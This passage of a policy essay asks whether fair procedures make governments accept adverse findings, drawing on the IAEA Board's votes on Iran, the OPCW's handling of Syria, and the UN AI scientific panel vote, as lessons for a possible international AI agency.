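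Power can also reduce support for an organisation. In an experiment in Germany and the United States, people had less confidence in organisations described as having extensive authority over their members. An agency that could halt training runs might therefore need good procedures just to inspire as much confidence as a weaker body.

### From citizens to governments

Public confidence in the agency could influence a government if voters punished it for defying the agency. But few voters would follow a dispute about test harnesses and confidence intervals, and some governments do not face free elections. If citizens also take their opinions from political leaders, a government may have more influence over public confidence in the agency than that confidence has over its decisions.

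Studies of elites come closer to the people who make these decisions. Researchers surveyed elites from several sectors and world regions, and attributed their confidence in international organisations to satisfaction with how democratic, effective and fair those organisations were. But such a survey cannot easily show which caused which, because an official who likes an organisation for other reasons may also rate its procedures generously.

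Diplomats also vote on instructions, so a delegate may find the staff's reasoning convincing and still vote against the finding because her government needs an ally's help on trade. And answering general questions about the UN or the IMF is very different from responding to a finding against the most valuable company in one's own country. The survey research is a reason to expect slightly more goodwill towards an agency with fair procedures, but it is poor evidence about how a government would treat an adverse finding.

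### Iran after June 2025

The IAEA Board found Iran non-compliant on 12 June 2025 by 19 votes to three, with 11 abstentions (UN Geneva, 2025). Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, according to MyJoyOnline. The case concerned traces of uranium at places Iran had never declared.

Iran had the benefit of some of the checks. The resolution, IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), gives the Board's reasons in 16 paragraphs, and the Board published it together with the Director General's reports. It cites five earlier resolutions asking Iran to cooperate, the first from June 2020, so Iran had years to reply. The Board regretted that Iran had still given no technically credible explanation for the particles. But no independent panel reviewed the staff's inferences, and Iran could not take the Board's finding to arbitration. The case therefore tests published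 reasons and the right of reply much better than it tests scientific review or appeal.

The Board also put off deciding when to report Iran to the Security Council, which left Tehran time to cooperate. Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment facility in a secure location and the replacement of older centrifuges, according to Chronicle India's *IAEA Finds Iran in Non-Compliance with Nuclear Obligations* (2025). The same day, it declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan to the IAEA. Inspectors were due there on 13 June, but Israeli attacks that began that day prevented the visit, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). The United States later joined the bombing, and Iran suspended cooperation with the agency.

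Much of what Iran did afterwards may have been a response to the bombing rather than to the finding. Its announcement on 12 June is better evidence of how it reacted to the finding, because it came before the attacks. In November 2025, the Board urged Iran to apply safeguards fully, and *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that Iran responded by cancelling an agreement on how inspections would resume at the bombed sites. Both times, Iran acted defiantly after an adverse vote, although it may have been looking for a reason to cancel the agreement.

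Support on the Board nevertheless grew. USIP's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran* (2024) gives the count for 2024, and Ynet's *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* gives the count for June 2026.

| Board decision on Iran | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024: censure for failing to cooperate | 20 | 2 | 12 |
| June 2025: finding of non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 |
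| June 2026: demand for information and access | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| September 2026: report to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

The Board's membership changes each year, so most of these totals are hard to compare, but the same states voted in June and September 2026. New members take their seats at the annual General Conference, which that year opened on 14 September (Global Issues' *IAEA chief underscores commitment to nuclear safety and verification* (2026)), five days after the Board's second vote. At least two states that had abstained in June supported the tougher measure in September. A report by Director General Rafael Grossi on 1 September, which recorded Iran's "continued refusal to engage the Agency", may have persuaded them, as may American lobbying or the war between Iran and the United States and Israel that had begun in February. The vote took place behind closed doors, and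 the totals don't show why these states changed their positions.

Iran's reaction to the referral shows that a state can stay in an agreement without complying with it. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, said that Iran had "neither stopped nor suspended its safeguards obligations" but could not carry them out during military operations (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026)). President Masoud Pezeshkian offered to accept verification, but only as part of a diplomatic agreement. According to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council was unlikely to act because Russia and China opposed the referral and can veto any measure.

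By November, Iran was telling the agency that inspections could not resume until the American military threat had gone (JNS, *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material*, 2026). The only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. At a Board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Tehran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Najafi replied that holding Iran responsible reversed cause and effect and blamed the victim (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026).

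Iran's argument about safety has some merit. Inspectors could be in danger at a site that might be bombed again, and the IAEA acknowledged that the attacks had created an unprecedented situation (Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). But Iran could describe its stock of highly enriched uranium without letting anyone into a damaged building. The agency put that stock at 440.9 kilograms just before the attacks and has been unable to verify it since. Iran may fear that telling inspectors where the uranium is would help its enemies find it.

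Foreign minister Abbas Araghchi made a similar complaint to the governments on the Board before their vote in June 2026. He pointed out that the attacks had come less than 24 hours after the 2025 finding, and he questioned whether the agency was again providing political cover (Tehran Times' *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections*). The timing does not prove that the finding caused the attacks, but a government that expects to be attacked after an adverse finding has a reason to keep inspectors out even if it trusts their science. An AI agency would have the same problem if its members could attack data centres in response to its findings, and better test reports would not solve it.

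### Syria before and after the change of government

Syria under Bashar al-Assad rejected the OPCW's findings and defied the demands that followed, but it never left the Chemical Weapons Convention. In June 2018 the Conference of member states voted by 82 to 24 to let OPCW staff name the perpetrators of chemical attacks. Syria and Russia said this went beyond the Convention, and Syria refused to work with the new Investigation and Identification Team. The team's first report, in April 2020, blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in March 2017. The Executive Council then gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and the places where it had made them, and Syria did not do so. On 21 April 2021 the Conference voted by 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's rights to vote and hold office.

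The number of states voting on Syria's side fell from 24 in 2018 to 15 in 2021. Between the votes, investigators published detailed reasons and Syria had a chance to comply. These steps may have persuaded some states, but the two votes were also about different questions. A government might have opposed giving staff a new power in 2018 without wanting to defend Syria in 2021.

Assad's government fell in December 2024. Director-General Fernando Arias visited Damascus two months later and met the new leaders. In March 2025 the new foreign minister, Asaad al-Shaibani, told the Executive Council in The Hague that Syria would destroy whatever remained of Assad's chemical weapons. OPCW teams began visiting suspected sites with the new authorities' help.

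The evidence about the old attacks had not changed, but Syria's new leaders had fought Assad and had strong reason to blame him. Romania's new government similarly asked inspectors in 1992 to look into its predecessor's plutonium. Syria's reversal is strong evidence that interests can decide whether a state accepts a finding. It also suggests that a finding can be useful long after the accused government has dismissed it, since the OPCW's reports gave the new leaders and their investigators a documented record to work from.

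### The vote on the UN's scientific panel

The General Assembly appointed the members of its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in February 2026 by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The United States, which has many of the leading AI developers, opposed the appointments even though the experts were found through a careful search and the panel has no power over anyone's models.

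The United States objected mainly to the panel itself, which it called an "overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", as Digital Watch reported. A better selection process could not have resolved that objection. Ukraine, by contrast, supported the panel but withheld its vote, probably because it was concerned about the Russian nominee.

The large majority is only weak evidence that members would support binding findings, since voting for a panel that writes summaries commits a government to very little. A vote count also gives the United States and Paraguay equal weight. An AI agency could work almost as well without Paraguay, but without American cooperation its staff might be unable to test several of the most capable systems in the world.

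In *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) suggested that an advisory council of 40 states review the panel's annual report, add dissenting opinions in footnotes, and change the wording if two-thirds agreed on an amendment. They hoped this would encourage political buy-in. The footnotes would suit a capability finding, because a government could record its disagreement and still comply. Letting governments amend the text would be much riskier, because a large bloc could rewrite a test result and the published reasons would no longer be the staff's own.

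### Power, interest and the undecided

A sceptic would say that governments accept findings that suit them or that someone can force on them, and choose their procedural arguments afterwards. Russia and China voted against all four Iran resolutions in the table, even as the evidence and the Board's membership changed. Syria changed its position when its rulers changed. Wasil similarly concludes from the two cases that international agreements do not completely remove the need for national buy-in.

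Agreement about the facts may not be enough to settle a dispute either. AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, argued that nobody really doubted the IAEA's main conclusions about Iran, yet bombs were still falling. That overstates the agreement, since Iran, Russia and China later called the Director General's reports political. But his broader point seems right, because governments can agree on how much uranium a country has enriched and still disagree about whether it has decided to build a weapon, or what to do if it has. Brundage expects a similar "last mile" problem in AI, where it might be easy to count the largest data centres but hard to tell whether a company had switched off an important safety feature.

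Defenders of procedure can concede most of this and still argue that procedure affects governments with less at stake. Between eight and 12 countries abstained on each Iran resolution, and 34 abstained on Syria in 2021. The accused states and their allies evidently think such countries can be persuaded. Before the vote in June 2026, Araghchi wrote to the foreign minister of every country on the Board. In September, Iran, Russia and China jointly said that the referral had no legal basis and politicised a technical matter. Some governments that already want to avoid a quarrel may use these complaints as an excuse to abstain, but better procedures would at least make the excuse less convincing.

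How much this would help depends on the voting rule. The 2025 finding passed by 19 votes to three, but a majority of all 35 members would have been 18. If the rules had required that majority, losing two supporters would have defeated the finding.

As a rough illustration, suppose that better procedures persuaded some abstainers on the imaginary 15-member council from the discussion of appeals, raising each member's chance of supporting a finding from 45% to 55% while the chance of opposition stayed at 40%. If findings lapsed without eight supporting votes, the share that survived would rise from about 35% to about 65%. If findings stood unless eight members opposed them, the share would stay at about 79%, because an abstention would already help a finding as much as a vote for it. An agency whose findings stood by default would therefore gain little from persuading undecided states and more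 from making opponents less determined, which is probably harder.

### Evidence that would separate the two views

The most informative votes would be those in which a government's interests favored one outcome and the review procedure supported the other. For example, an American ally might uphold a finding against an American company after an independent panel had confirmed it, or China might accept a well-reviewed clearance of an American model. Interest alone would not easily explain either vote. Votes in which a government condemns its rival are weak evidence about the effect of checks, however good the procedure was.

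An agency could also compare the same members' support for similar findings before and after it introduced a new check, such as scientific review. If the review mattered, support should rise most among countries without a close tie to either side. If support rose only among countries that had recently signed a trade deal with the accuser, the sceptics would have the better explanation. The Board votes of June and September 2026 allow only a poor comparison because, although the voters were the same, the resolutions differed and the votes took place during a war.

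Random assignment would be better. An agency could give every serious finding a full review, but choose by lot whether a panel examined each routine finding before or after publication, and then compare how often the assessed states objected. If states normally objected to half of the findings and early review reduced this to 40%, the agency would need about 390 findings in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 50 findings a year, that would take nearly 16 years. If early review reduced objections to 25%, 58 findings in each group would be enough, which could take less than three years.

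Researchers could get a quicker answer by showing diplomats invented findings about allies and rivals, some with an independent review and some without, and asking how they would advise their governments to vote. Diplomats might give more principled advice in a survey than in a real dispute, but their answers would bear more directly on whether checks lead states to accept findings than ordinary citizens' confidence in the UN does.

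Comparisons between existing organisations are less reliable, because governments choose the procedures. They may grant generous hearings where little is at stake, and then comply because it is easy. They may also agree only to limits they already meet, so that compliance is high even though the agreement has changed nothing. Or they may demand the most elaborate checks where they trust each other least, which would make the checks appear to cause states to reject findings.

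Studying a change forced on the organisation from outside would partly avoid this problem. One example is the creation of an Ombudsperson for the UN's al-Qaida sanctions list in 2009, after the first *Kadi* judgment. Researchers could compare how reliably governments froze assets under that list and under the UN's other lists before and after the change. If enforcement of the al-Qaida list improved more, the new procedure would be a plausible reason, but so would changes in the threat from al-Qaida.
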